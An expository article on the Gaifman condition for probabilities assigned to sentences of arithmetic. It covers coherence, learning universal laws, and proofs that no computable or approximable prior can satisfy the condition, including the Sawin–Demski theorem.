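# The Gaifman condition on probabilities of mathematical sentences

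## What does the Gaifman condition say?

The Gaifman condition is a requirement on the probabilities assigned to the sentences of a formal language. It ties the probability of a general statement, such as "some number has property F", to the probabilities of the particular cases, "0 has F", "1 has F" and so on. It is named after the logician Haim Gaifman, who studied such assignments in *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964). Around 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, considered requiring priors over mathematical statements to meet the condition. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. They rejected the requirement because no prior over arithmetic that a computer could calculate, or even approximate, can meet it.

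Probability theory usually assigns probabilities to events, represented as sets of possible outcomes. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, point out that people always describe events in some language, so one can assign probabilities to the descriptions instead. They credit the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with the first programme of this kind. Carnap's language had names for individuals and simple predicates ("a is red") but no words for "all" or "some". Gaifman worked with a full first-order language, which has both, so he had to settle how the probability of "some x is red" relates to the probabilities of "a is red", "b is red" and the rest.

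### Sentences, numerals and models

The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, the successor operation S (adding one), addition, multiplication, "equals" and "less than". It also has variables x, y and so on, the connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"), and the quantifiers ∃x ("there is an x such that") and ∀x ("for every x"). A sentence is a formula with no open variables. A formula φ(x) with an open variable, such as "x is even", is neither true nor false, but it becomes a sentence if we put a quantifier in front or replace x with a numeral, the term that names a particular natural number. The numeral for three is S(S(S(0))), or 3 for short. The sentences φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … are the instances of ∃x φ(x) and of ∀x φ(x).

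Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual first-order axiom system for the natural numbers. Its axioms are basic facts about successor, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction for every formula of the language. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers. Under such a coding, "x codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA" can be written as an ordinary arithmetical formula, and "PA is inconsistent" as the sentence that some x satisfies it.

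Logicians sort sentences by the quantifiers that stand in front of a condition which one can check mechanically for any given numbers.

| Class | Form | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Σ1 | some x | some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA |
| Π1 | every x | every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes |
| Σ2 | some x, every y | there is a number beyond which no twin primes occur |
| Π2 | every x, some y | beyond every number there are twin primes |

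The negation of a Σ1 sentence is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, and the negation of a Σ2 sentence is equivalent to a Π2 sentence. The classification continues in the same way with Σ3, Π3 and so on.

A model of some axioms is a structure in which the axioms are true. It consists of a collection of objects, called the domain, and an interpretation of the symbols over that domain. The sentence ∀x φ(x) is true in a model when φ holds of every object in the domain (*Logic and Probability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013), and ∃x φ(x) is true when φ holds of at least one. Both definitions apply to all the objects in the domain, including any that the language has no name for.

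In the standard model, which consists of the ordinary natural numbers, the difference does not matter, because every element has a numeral that names it. But PA also has nonstandard models, which contain extra elements that no numeral names. For example, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so one can add "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom without contradiction. Every consistent set of axioms has a model, and in any model of these axioms, some element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". No ordinary number codes such a proof, so this element must be an extra one, larger than every ordinary number.

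### Coherent probabilities

Let P assign a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence of arithmetic. P is coherent if it obeys two rules, given here in the form used by Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*:

- If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The familiar laws of probability follow. Since φ ∨ ¬φ is a theorem and φ and ¬φ exclude each other, P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ). If PA proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and ¬ψ exclude each other, so P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ) is at most 1, and P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). The addition rule applies to two sentences at a time, so repeating it covers any finite number of sentences. It does not cover infinitely many, because every sentence of the language has finite length and so cannot contain an infinite "or".

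P is coherent exactly when there is a probability measure over the models of PA such that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the probability that φ is true in a randomly chosen model. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, interprets such an assignment as uncertainty about which model is the "true" natural numbers. A coherent reasoner is therefore certain of every theorem of PA, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe to prove, and can be doubtful only about sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves.

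*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) uses a stronger logic, but its proof carries over to PA. The proof assigns the probability P(φ) to the set of models in which φ is true. Extending this assignment to a full measure requires countable additivity: the probabilities of countably many non-overlapping sets must add up to the probability of their union. This follows from the compactness theorem, which states that if every finite part of a collection of sentences has a model, so does the whole collection. So if a shrinking sequence of these sets of models has an empty intersection, one of the sets must already be empty, and no probability can be lost in the limit. Countable additivity over the models of PA therefore follows from coherence, but the Gaifman condition, which looks like the same property, does not.

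### The condition in its two forms

P satisfies the Gaifman condition if, for every formula φ(x),

P(∃x φ(x)) = supₙ P(φ(0) ∨ φ(1) ∨ … ∨ φ(n)).

The supremum is the smallest number that none of these probabilities exceeds. Each longer disjunction is at least as probable as the one before, so the supremum is also the limit as n grows. The same requirement for "every" uses conjunctions and the infimum, the largest number that none of the probabilities falls below:

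P(∀x φ(x)) = infₙ P(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)).

For coherent P the two forms are equivalent. Every x has φ just when no x lacks it, so

P(∀x φ(x)) = 1 − P(∃x ¬φ(x))
= 1 − supₙ P(¬φ(0) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(n))
= 1 − supₙ [1 − P(φ(0) ∧ … ∧ φ(n))]
= infₙ P(φ(0) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)).

The step from the first line to the second uses the "some" form, and the other steps use only coherence. Replacing φ with ¬φ gives the argument in the other direction.

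Coherence already implies half of the condition. Any finite disjunction of instances implies ∃x φ(x), so P(∃x φ(x)) is at least the supremum of the probabilities of these disjunctions. The Gaifman condition adds that it is at most this supremum. P must therefore assign probability 0 to the case where something satisfies φ but none of 0, 1, 2, … does.

A coherent assignment can violate the Gaifman condition. Suppose the standard model has weight 1/2, and a model of PA in which "PA is inconsistent" is true has the other 1/2. Let P(φ) be the total weight of the models in which φ is true. P is coherent because it comes from a measure over models. Now let φ(x) be "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". The sentence ∃x φ(x) is false in the standard model and true in the other, so its probability is 1/2. But for any particular number, such as 7, a finite check settles whether it codes such a proof. PA proves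 the result of every such check, and the result is always no. So φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all false in both models. Every finite disjunction of them has probability 0, so the supremum is 0, but the condition requires it to equal the probability of ∃x φ(x), which is 1/2.

Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 1/2 to "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1" but probability 1 to each finite conjunction of its instances. This violates the "every" form of the condition. Checking instances would never raise the reasoner's probability for the general statement. The condition rules out this kind of failure, which makes it attractive to people who want to learn universal laws from their instances.

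### Names for everything

The 1/2 is missing because the nonstandard model contains an object that has the property but has no name in the language. Mercier and colleagues show with a short argument that the condition holds if P comes from a countably additive measure over models in which every element has a name. In such a model, ∃x φ(x) is true exactly when at least one of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … is true, so the set of models of ∃x φ(x) is the union of the sets of models of the instances. Because the measure is countably additive, the measure of this union is the supremum of the measures of the finite unions, which correspond to the finite disjunctions.

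Mercier and colleagues make the stronger claim that named domains are enough by themselves, given the two rules of coherence with "true in all these models" in place of "provable". They take countable additivity from a lemma they credit to Gaifman and Snir, who proved it for probabilities defined to satisfy the Gaifman condition. Without that condition, the lemma can fail, as a lottery with tickets 0, 1, 2, … and exactly one winner shows. Some finitely additive probabilities give every finite set of tickets 0 and the set of all tickets 1. Let the probability of a sentence be that of the set of tickets whose winning would make it true. Every ticket has a name, and both rules hold, but "some ticket wins" has probability 1 while "one of the tickets 0 to n wins" has probability 0 for every n.

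So countable additivity has to be assumed here. Hutter and colleagues point out that the compactness argument works for the collection of all models but fails for the smaller collection of models that have names for the relevant objects. On that smaller collection, the Gaifman condition takes the place of compactness.

They also prove a converse. For first-order arithmetic, a model is "separating" in their sense if, whenever ∃x φ(x) is true in the model, some named element satisfies φ. A coherent P satisfies the Gaifman condition if and only if the corresponding measure gives the set of non-separating models probability 0. To see why the condition gives this set probability 0, fix a formula φ(x) and consider the models in which φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … are all true but ∀x φ(x) is false. The probability of this set of models is the infimum over n of P(φ(0) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)) minus P(∀x φ(x)), which is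 0 by the condition. Every non-separating model lies in such a set for some φ. There are only countably many formulas, so the union of these sets also has probability 0.

The condition can thus reasonably be read as "every object has a name", although a separating model may also contain unnamed elements. Removing them does not change the truth value of any sentence. If the model is a model of PA, removing them leaves the standard model, and the impossibility results rely on this fact.

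### Gaifman's extension theorem

Gaifman used the condition in 1964 to extend probabilities from simple sentences to complicated ones. He took a language with a name for every member of some fixed set and started with a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences without quantifiers. He proved that exactly one probability on all the sentences agrees with that assignment and satisfies the condition.

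Uniqueness is the easier part to prove. When φ is quantifier-free, any finite disjunction of its instances is too, so the probability of each disjunction is already known. The supremum of these probabilities is the probability of ∃x φ(x). Likewise, the infimum over finite conjunctions is the probability of ∀x φ(x). The same argument then applies to each further layer of quantifiers in turn.

Coin tosses illustrate what the condition adds to coherence. Suppose a fair coin is tossed infinitely many times, independently. The first n tosses include a head with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so "some toss lands heads" has probability 1. For the same reason, "some toss after toss n lands heads" has probability 1 for each n, and so does any finite conjunction of such sentences. The Gaifman condition then gives probability 1 to "after every toss there is a later head", that is, to infinitely many heads. Coherence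 alone does not guarantee this. Suppose instead that the coin is fair for the first k tosses and always lands tails after that, and let k grow. In the limit, we can obtain a coherent assignment that gives every finite pattern of tosses its usual probability but gives probability 1 to "heads stop at some point".

Existence is harder to prove, and Gaifman and Snir prove it for arithmetic with added "empirical" symbols, like H, whose meaning can vary from world to world. If these include a function symbol f, the extension exists only when, for each n, the probabilities of f(n) = 0, f(n) = 1 and so on add up to 1. The infinite lottery breaks this rule if f(0) is the number of the winning ticket.

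Gaifman and Snir trace the condition to an abstract that Gaifman wrote for a congress in 1960. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him in a 1966 paper that extended his framework to a language with infinitely long conjunctions and disjunctions. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, describes Gaifman, Scott and Krauss as adapting model theory, the study of truth in structures, to probability. In Gaifman and Snir's 1982 version, every world has the ordinary natural numbers as its domain and interprets the arithmetical symbols in the standard way. A sentence of pure arithmetic therefore has probability 1 if true and 0 if false, and only sentences with empirical symbols can have a probability in between.

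## Why would one want a prior to satisfy it?

The Gaifman condition is attractive because it helps a reasoner learn universal laws from their instances. Someone who keeps seeing ravens, all of them black, should grow more confident that all ravens are black, and this confidence should approach certainty if the sightings go on forever. On learning ψ, a Bayesian reasoner replaces P(φ) with the conditional probability P(φ | ψ) = P(φ ∧ ψ)/P(ψ), which is defined when P(ψ) is positive. The prior therefore determines which laws the reasoner can learn.

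### Three priors for black ravens

Suppose there are endlessly many ravens, with the names 0, 1, 2 and so on. A reasoner gives probability 1/2 to the law "all ravens are black" and 1/2 to the hypothesis that a separate flip of a fair coin decides each raven's colour. Under the law, the first n ravens are certain to be black. Under the coin hypothesis, they are all black with probability 2⁻ⁿ. So

P(law | first n ravens are black) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 · 2⁻ⁿ) = 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ).

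This is 8/9 after three black ravens, and it tends to 1.

Suppose a third hypothesis says that every raven with a name is black but some raven without a name is not, and each of the three hypotheses starts with probability 1/3. The probability of the law after n black ravens becomes 1/(2 + 2⁻ⁿ), which tends to 1/2. The sightings are evidence against the coin hypothesis, but they fit the law and the unnamed exception equally well, so they can never make one more probable than the other. Hutter and colleagues give a similar example, in which they add an endless chain of extra numbers to the ordinary ones and let a property hold of everything except one of the extra numbers.

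They also consider a reasoner who believes only in the coins, and so treats every colour pattern of the first n ravens as equally likely. This prior gives the law probability 0, even though it may look like the most neutral choice. The law implies that the first m ravens are black, so its probability is at most 2⁻ᵐ for every m. The reasoner is therefore certain from the start that a non-black raven exists, and no number of black ravens changes that. The next raven has probability 1/2 of being black, whatever has come before.

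The table gives the probability of the law under each prior.

| Prior | Before any sightings | After 3 black ravens | After 10 black ravens | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law or coins | 1/2 | 8/9 | 1024/1025 | 1 |
| Law, coins or unnamed exception | 1/3 | 8/17 | 1024/2049 | 1/2 |
| Coins only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The learning theorem

Hutter and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for all three rows. Write aₙ for the probability of the first n instances, P(φ(0) ∧ … ∧ φ(n−1)). Then P(∀x φ(x) | first n instances) tends to 1 exactly when

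- P(∀x φ(x)) is positive, and
- aₙ tends to P(∀x φ(x)) as n grows.

The law implies its instances, so the probability of the law together with the first n instances is P(∀x φ(x)), and the conditional probability of the law given those instances is P(∀x φ(x))/aₙ. The numbers aₙ never increase and never fall below P(∀x φ(x)), so they have a limit L that is at least P(∀x φ(x)). If P(∀x φ(x)) is positive, the ratio tends to P(∀x φ(x))/L, which equals 1 exactly when L = P(∀x φ(x)). If P(∀x φ(x)) is 0, the ratio is 0 wherever it is defined, so it cannot tend to 1.

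Let L be the probability that φ holds for every object with a name. The Gaifman condition for φ is the equation L = P(∀x φ(x)). The difference between the two sides is the probability that the law ∀x φ(x) has exceptions but none with a name. If, for example, P(∀x φ(x)) is 1/3 and L is 2/3, then checking named instances can never raise confidence in the law above (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, however many of them hold.

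A reasoner does not need the condition to predict individual cases. The probability that the next instance holds, given that the first n do, is aₙ₊₁/aₙ, which tends to 1 whenever L is positive. After three black ravens, the reasoner who allows for an unnamed exception gives probability 33/34 to the next one being black, while the reasoner who considers only the law and the coins gives 17/18. Violating the condition does not worsen the first reasoner's predictions about named ravens; it only keeps that reasoner from becoming certain of the general statement.

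Mercier and colleagues offer several reasons for a reasoner to give the unnamed exception probability 0. Work on inductive logic, the theory of how far evidence supports a hypothesis, has often assumed a sequence of individuals that an observer meets one by one. Then "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. Someone who thinks the world contains more things than any list could name can still keep to the list. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty should remain once every observation has been made. Others may say that the theory only has to cover things people will actually come across, or that statisticians need such sequences to define how their methods behave in the long run. Arithmetic gives a simpler reason, because the natural numbers are supposed to be 0, 1, 2 and so on, and nothing else.

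### The condition and Gaifman inductivity

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list properties that people have wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics in *Logical Induction* (2016). One of them is Gaifman inductivity, which says that the reasoner's belief in a true Π1 sentence should approach 1 as the reasoner sees more of its instances and, in the limit, all of them. They credit this demand to Gaifman's 1964 paper and name Hutter and colleagues as later advocates.

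A prior can satisfy the Gaifman condition without being inductive. The condition is an equation between probabilities within one assignment, while inductivity concerns how belief changes as instances come in. Gaifman's extension theorem lets us extend the coins-only prior to quantified sentences so that it satisfies the condition, but the probability that all ravens are black then stays at zero however many black ravens we observe. To learn a law from its instances, a reasoner must also give the law a positive prior probability.

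For Π1 sentences of pure arithmetic, the Gaifman condition alone is enough to make a coherent prior over PA inductive. If such a sentence is true, PA proves each of its instances, so a coherent reasoner gives them all probability 1 from the outset, and conditioning on them changes nothing. The prior can therefore be inductive only if it already gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. The condition ensures this because the infimum of 1, 1, 1, … is 1. A reasoner can become gradually more confident in a true Π1 sentence by checking instances only if it has not yet worked them all out.

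Gaifman and Snir prove a convergence theorem for every hypothesis in their language, universal or not. Suppose the evidence eventually distinguishes any two worlds, as a complete list of raven colours would if only colour varied. Then the probability of each hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds with prior probability 0. They also show that two reasoners will come to agree with probability 1 if, roughly speaking, they rule out the same things at the start. Neither result includes an estimate of how long this takes.

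Gaifman and Snir call this only an "inner justification", since the prior itself determines which worlds count as exceptions. The coins-only reasoner satisfies the theorem's conditions but stays wrong forever in a world where every raven is black. That world counts as an exception because the prior gave it probability 0.

### The conflict with non-dogmatism

The condition also forces some consistent sentences to have probability 0. In an example from Hutter and colleagues, the language has one name, a, and one predicate, "black". The sentence "a is black, but something is not black" is consistent, because it is true in a world with one black thing called a and one white thing. But its only instance is "a is black, but a is not black", a contradiction, so the condition gives the sentence probability 0.

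Arithmetic has infinitely many names, but the same problem arises with "PA is inconsistent". PA refutes every instance of this sentence but not the sentence itself, so the condition gives probability 0 to a sentence that is consistent with PA. A prior is non-dogmatic if it gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to every sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Therefore, no coherent prior over PA can be non-dogmatic and also satisfy the Gaifman condition.

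Hutter and colleagues prove that any set of sentences with a model also has a separating model in some larger language, that is, one in which every true "some" sentence has a named example. If the condition takes the added names into account, it no longer forces "PA is inconsistent" to have probability 0. But 0, 1, 2, … are then no longer all the names, so seeing those instances need not make the reasoner sure of the law. The same difficulty arises when Hutter and colleagues consider an operator that means "the x such that". The operator lets the language describe nonstandard numbers, and their guarantee of learning from the ordinary numbers fails. They leave it out of their logic.

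### A weaker positivity rule

To rule out unwanted zeros, Hutter and colleagues use a principle they credit to Antoine Augustin Cournot (1843): if someone picks out an event in advance and it has probability 0, it will not happen. Conversely, anything that could happen should have positive probability. They state this as a rule about sentences, in two strengths:

- **Strong Cournot rule:** every sentence that has a model has positive probability.
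- **Cournot rule:** every sentence that has a separating model has positive probability.

In the example with one name, the strong rule conflicts with the Gaifman condition because "a is black, but something is not black" has models but no separating ones. The weaker rule lets this sentence have probability 0. Hutter and colleagues show that a prior can learn every universal law that has a separating model if and only if the prior satisfies both the Gaifman condition and the weaker rule.

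If a prior satisfies both the Cournot rule and the Gaifman condition, the learning theorem applies to every law that has a separating model. Conversely, suppose a prior can learn all these laws. Any sentence ψ is equivalent to the "law" ∀x(ψ ∧ x = x), so the learning theorem implies that P(ψ) is positive whenever ψ has a separating model, which is the Cournot rule. The theorem also gives the Gaifman condition for each of these laws.

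That leaves laws ∀x φ(x) that have no separating model. Such a law fails in some separating model, so there is a named counterexample t. Let χ be the sentence ¬φ(t). The law ∀x(φ(x) ∨ χ) is true in that model, so the condition holds for it:

P(∀x φ(x) ∨ χ) = limₙ P((φ(0) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)) ∨ χ).

Here χ contradicts ∀x φ(x), and it also contradicts the conjunction once n is large enough to include t. Subtracting P(χ) from both sides leaves the Gaifman condition for φ.

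Hutter and colleagues also prove that a prior satisfying both requirements exists. List all the sentences that have a separating model as σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, …. For each σᵢ, choose a separating model in which it is true and give that model weight 1/(i(i+1)). The weights add up to 1 because 1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1). Let P(φ) be the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true. Each σᵢ then has probability at least 1/(i(i+1)), so the Cournot rule holds. The Gaifman condition holds because all the weight is on separating models. The proof does not provide a way to calculate P, since no mechanical procedure can determine which sentences have separating models. Over arithmetic, it is impossible even to approximate such a prior.

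The same construction works using only models of PA, with "black" as an extra predicate. "All ravens are black" then has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because both it and its negation have separating models. "PA is inconsistent" has probability 0. This does not violate the Cournot rule, because the sentence is false in every separating model of PA.

### Is the zero a fault?

Conditioning cannot raise a probability of 0, because P(φ ∧ ψ) is at most P(φ). For this reason, Gaifman and Snir call it a kind of dogmatism to give a consistent sentence probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues appeal to Cromwell's law, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the rule that one should reserve probabilities 1 and 0 for logical truths and falsehoods. They extend the rule to mathematics, where a reasoner should avoid 0 and 1 until a sentence is proved or disproved. A reasoner who gives "PA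 is inconsistent" probability 0 is certain that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

The charge of dogmatism is weak for the sentence "PA is inconsistent". Gaifman and Snir count a sentence as consistent only if it is true in some world, and all their worlds share the ordinary natural numbers. "PA is inconsistent" is true in none of them, so by their definitions giving it probability 0 is no more dogmatic than giving 0 to "2 + 2 = 5". Anyone who uses a coherent prior over PA also already relies on PA being consistent. If it were not, PA would prove both φ and ¬φ, each would have probability 1, and the addition rule would give their disjunction probability 2.

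The Gaifman condition is stronger for sentences whose truth is harder to establish. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent prior over PA that satisfies the condition gives every sentence of arithmetic probability 1 if it is true of the natural numbers and 0 if it is false. The sentence "beyond every number there are twin primes" therefore has probability 0 or 1 before the reasoner has seen any evidence. Such a prior suits an ideal reasoner who already knows every truth about the natural numbers, but it cannot represent uncertainty about unsolved problems in arithmetic.

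## Why can no computable or approximable prior satisfy it?

A coherent prior over PA that satisfies the Gaifman condition must assign probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. An algorithm for computing it could therefore decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is true, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

### The collapse into arithmetical truth

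Mercier and colleagues prove by induction on quantifiers that the probabilities match the truth. The induction starts with sentences that a finite calculation can settle, such as "2 + 2 = 5" or "some number between 1 and 100 is divisible by 7 and by 11". PA proves every true sentence of this kind and refutes every false one, so coherence alone gives the true ones probability 1 and the false ones probability 0.

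Next take a Σ1 sentence ∃x ψ(x), where calculation settles ψ(n) for each number n.

- If the sentence is true, then ψ(k) is true for some k. PA proves ψ(k), and therefore ∃x ψ(x), which has probability 1.
- If the sentence is false, PA refutes each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), …. Every finite disjunction of them has probability 0, so the supremum is 0, and by the Gaifman condition P(∃x ψ(x)) = 0.

The false case needs the condition because PA cannot refute some false Σ1 sentences, such as "PA is inconsistent". Mercier and colleagues justify the Σ1 step only by the fact that PA proves all true Σ1 sentences. This doesn't cover the false ones, but the argument above does. Since P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), the result for Σ1 sentences extends to Π1 sentences.

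Now suppose that P matches the truth for all Σn and Πn sentences, and take ∃x ψ(x), where ψ(x) is Πn. If it is true, some instance ψ(k) is true and has probability 1, so ∃x ψ(x) has probability 1 as well. If it is false, every instance has probability 0, and coherence gives

P(ψ(0) ∨ … ∨ ψ(m)) ≤ P(ψ(0)) + … + P(ψ(m)) = 0

for every m. By the Gaifman condition, P(∃x ψ(x)) = 0. This settles the Σn+1 sentences, and negation settles the Πn+1 sentences. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers in front, so the induction reaches all of them.

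The Gaifman condition gives "beyond every number there are twin primes" probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If there are infinitely many twin primes, a calculation can confirm each instance, "there are twin primes beyond n", so every instance has probability 1, and so does the general statement. If there are no twin primes beyond some number k, then "there are no twin primes beyond k" is a true Π1 sentence. It has probability 1 even if PA cannot prove it, so the general statement has probability 0.

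A shorter proof uses separating models. A prior that satisfies the condition puts all its probability on these models, and every separating model of PA makes the same sentences true as the standard model does.

A reasoner cannot avoid this result by starting out unsure of the axioms. The proof uses PA only for calculations that can also be done in Robinson arithmetic, a finite list of simple axioms. Let Q be the conjunction of these axioms, and suppose P(Q) is positive. Since "∃x φ(x) and Q" is equivalent to "∃x (φ(x) and Q)", the conditional probabilities P(φ | Q) also satisfy the Gaifman condition, so they are 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods.

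### Tarski's theorem

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. Suppose True(x) were such a formula. Gödel's coding lets us construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "True(x) does not hold of the code of L". If L is true, True(x) fails to hold of the code of a true sentence. If L is false, True(x) holds of the code of a false sentence. Both cases contradict the assumption about True(x).

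Now suppose that P were arithmetically definable. Since probabilities are real numbers, this means that a formula defines a rational number g(φ, n) within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ), for each sentence φ and each n. If P(φ) is always 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods, then φ is true exactly when

|1 − g(φ, n)| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ for every n.

If an algorithm could compute P, a formula of arithmetic could describe that algorithm and so express that P gives a sentence probability 1. This formula would define arithmetical truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem, so no algorithm can compute P.

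Approximation fails for the same reason. Suppose an algorithm produces a sequence of guesses that converges to P(φ). Because P(φ) is either 0 or 1, φ is true exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is above 1/2. This condition can again be written as a formula of arithmetic, with only two quantifiers in front. Adding symbols such as "black" to the language does not help, because a definition of P for the larger language would also define P for the sentences of pure arithmetic.

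Mercier and colleagues point out that Gaifman and Snir essentially stated this in 1982, without a proof. In Gaifman and Snir's setting, the collapse follows from the setup, because all their worlds share the ordinary natural numbers. The 2026 theorem starts from all models of PA, including nonstandard ones, and shows that the Gaifman condition alone forces the same collapse.

### What coherence alone costs

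Even without the Gaifman condition, no coherent prior over PA is computable. To prove this, Mercier and colleagues turn a computable prior into a procedure that would decide every sentence of arithmetic.

Suppose an algorithm could calculate P to any accuracy. Go through a list of all sentences and accept either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the conjunction of everything accepted so far at positive probability. If A is that conjunction and φ is the next sentence, then

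P(A ∧ φ) + P(A ∧ ¬φ) = P(A) > 0,

so at least one of the two terms on the left is positive. Calculate both more and more accurately until one of them is clearly above 0, and accept the corresponding sentence. Since coherence gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes, the accepted sentences never contradict PA. The procedure would thus produce a complete and consistent extension of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, rules out.

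The search needs only lower bounds that rise towards P, so no algorithm can supply even these. No algorithm can supply upper bounds that fall towards P either, since an upper bound on P(¬φ) gives a lower bound on P(φ).

Approximable coherent priors do exist. Mercier and colleagues construct one from a 1960 observation by the logician Solomon Feferman. Their construction goes through the list of sentences again and accepts each one, unless PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. The prior gives probability 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the rest. No algorithm can always tell whether a refutation exists, but a program can assume there is none and reverse its decision if it finds one. The decision about the first sentence changes at most once. After it has settled, the decision about the second changes at most once more, and so on, so every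 decision settles eventually.

Conditioning never changes a prior whose only values are 0 and 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore run the construction from several starting points, such as "raven 0 is black" and "raven 0 is not black", and average the results. The average is still coherent and approximable, and seeing raven 0 can now change it. By the collapse theorem, the average must violate the Gaifman condition for some formula.

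Mercier and colleagues do not think an approximable prior is good enough for practical use. At any stage, the estimate may be far from the true value, and nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also use methods that are exact only in the limit, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve, while approximable priors come with no guarantee about this.

### The July 2013 workshop

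On 4 July 2013, Laurent (2013), in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, recommended the work of Hutter and colleagues to a mailing list. Abram Demski, who had published his own logical prior the year before, replied on 16 July that participants at a MIRI workshop had discussed the Gaifman condition and decided that it was "probably a bad idea".

Demski described the collapse in terms of learning. A reasoner who satisfies the condition and learns all the true atomic statements of arithmetic, such as 2 + 3 = 5, will converge to the right answer on every sentence with one quantifier. This is like learning all those sentences, so the reasoner will also converge to the right answer on sentences with two quantifiers, and so on for any number of quantifiers. No algorithm can approximate the result, and Demski concluded that the condition seemed useless for a prior meant to represent uncertainty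 about mathematics.

Hutter answered the next day. He agreed that his prior gives probability 1 to everything true of the natural numbers once it takes Peano's axioms as given, but he had designed it as a model of induction, not of uncertainty about unprovable truths. He suggested that someone unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 should treat the axioms as universal hypotheses and learn them from arithmetical data. He called the prior a "theoretical gold standard", like Ray Solomonoff's universal prior for predicting sequences. He acknowledged that Solomonoff's prior is approximable and his own is not even arithmetically definable, but said that his is more powerful at induction. He thought practical approximations should still satisfy the Gaifman condition for "hypotheses of practical interest".

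This defence is consistent with the impossibility result, but the result limits what "approximation" can mean. No algorithm can produce guesses that converge to Hutter's prior on every sentence, so for some sentences any practical version must converge to a different value or not converge at all.

Demski had suggested a compromise at the workshop, called Gaifman inductivity, which requires convergence only for Π1 sentences. A reasoner who achieved it would become certain that PA is consistent, and that every other consistent system of axioms that a computer can list is consistent, because each of these facts is a true Π1 sentence. Gaifman inductivity also looks much easier to achieve, because one can approximate the truth of a Π1 sentence by guessing that it is true until a counterexample appears.

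Will Sawin, then at Princeton, proved that even this demand has an unwelcome consequence. He and Demski wrote up the result that month, and MIRI's *New report* announced the write-up's release in December 2014. According to the abstract, a prior that converges on true Π1 sentences and has some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

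### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Let Pₛ(φ) be an algorithm's estimate for φ at stage s, and suppose that these estimates converge to P(φ). Two further assumptions are enough for a proof:

- P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.
- If P(φ) = 1 and PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(ψ) = 0.

The second assumption is a small part of coherence. It does not even require the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1.

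Under these assumptions, every false Π2 sentence has probability 0. If "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" is false, then for some number k the sentence "no y satisfies R(k, y)" is true. This true Π1 sentence has probability 1, so the original sentence, which contradicts it, has probability 0.

True Π2 sentences can do almost as badly. Choose a small positive number ε, such as 1/1000. The coding behind Tarski's theorem also gives us a sentence G for which PA proves

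G ↔ for every m there is a stage s > m with Pₛ(G) < ε.

G is true exactly when the estimates for G fall below ε at infinitely many stages, so G is equivalent to a Π2 sentence.

Suppose G were false. Then after some stage the estimates for G would never fall below ε, so their limit P(G) would be at least ε. But false Π2 sentences have probability 0, so G must be true. The estimates therefore fall below ε infinitely often, and since they converge, their limit is at most ε. The reasoner thus gives a true sentence probability at most 1/1000, and a smaller ε makes the error worse.

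The proof constructs G to make one particular algorithm fail, and a different algorithm needs a different G. It leaves open whether more ordinary Π2 sentences, such as the one about twin primes, would get a low probability.

Even a very crude reasoner could meet the two assumptions. It could give probability 1 to the true Σ1 and Π1 sentences and 0 to all other sentences. These probabilities are approximable, but they are incoherent because "beyond every number there are twin primes" and its negation both get 0.

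### Adding full coherence

No fully coherent prior that is computable or approximable can satisfy the Gaifman condition. Garrabrant and colleagues state that no reasoner can be computably approximable, coherent in the limit and Gaifman inductive all at once. We can prove this by combining the search for a complete extension of PA with the sentence G.

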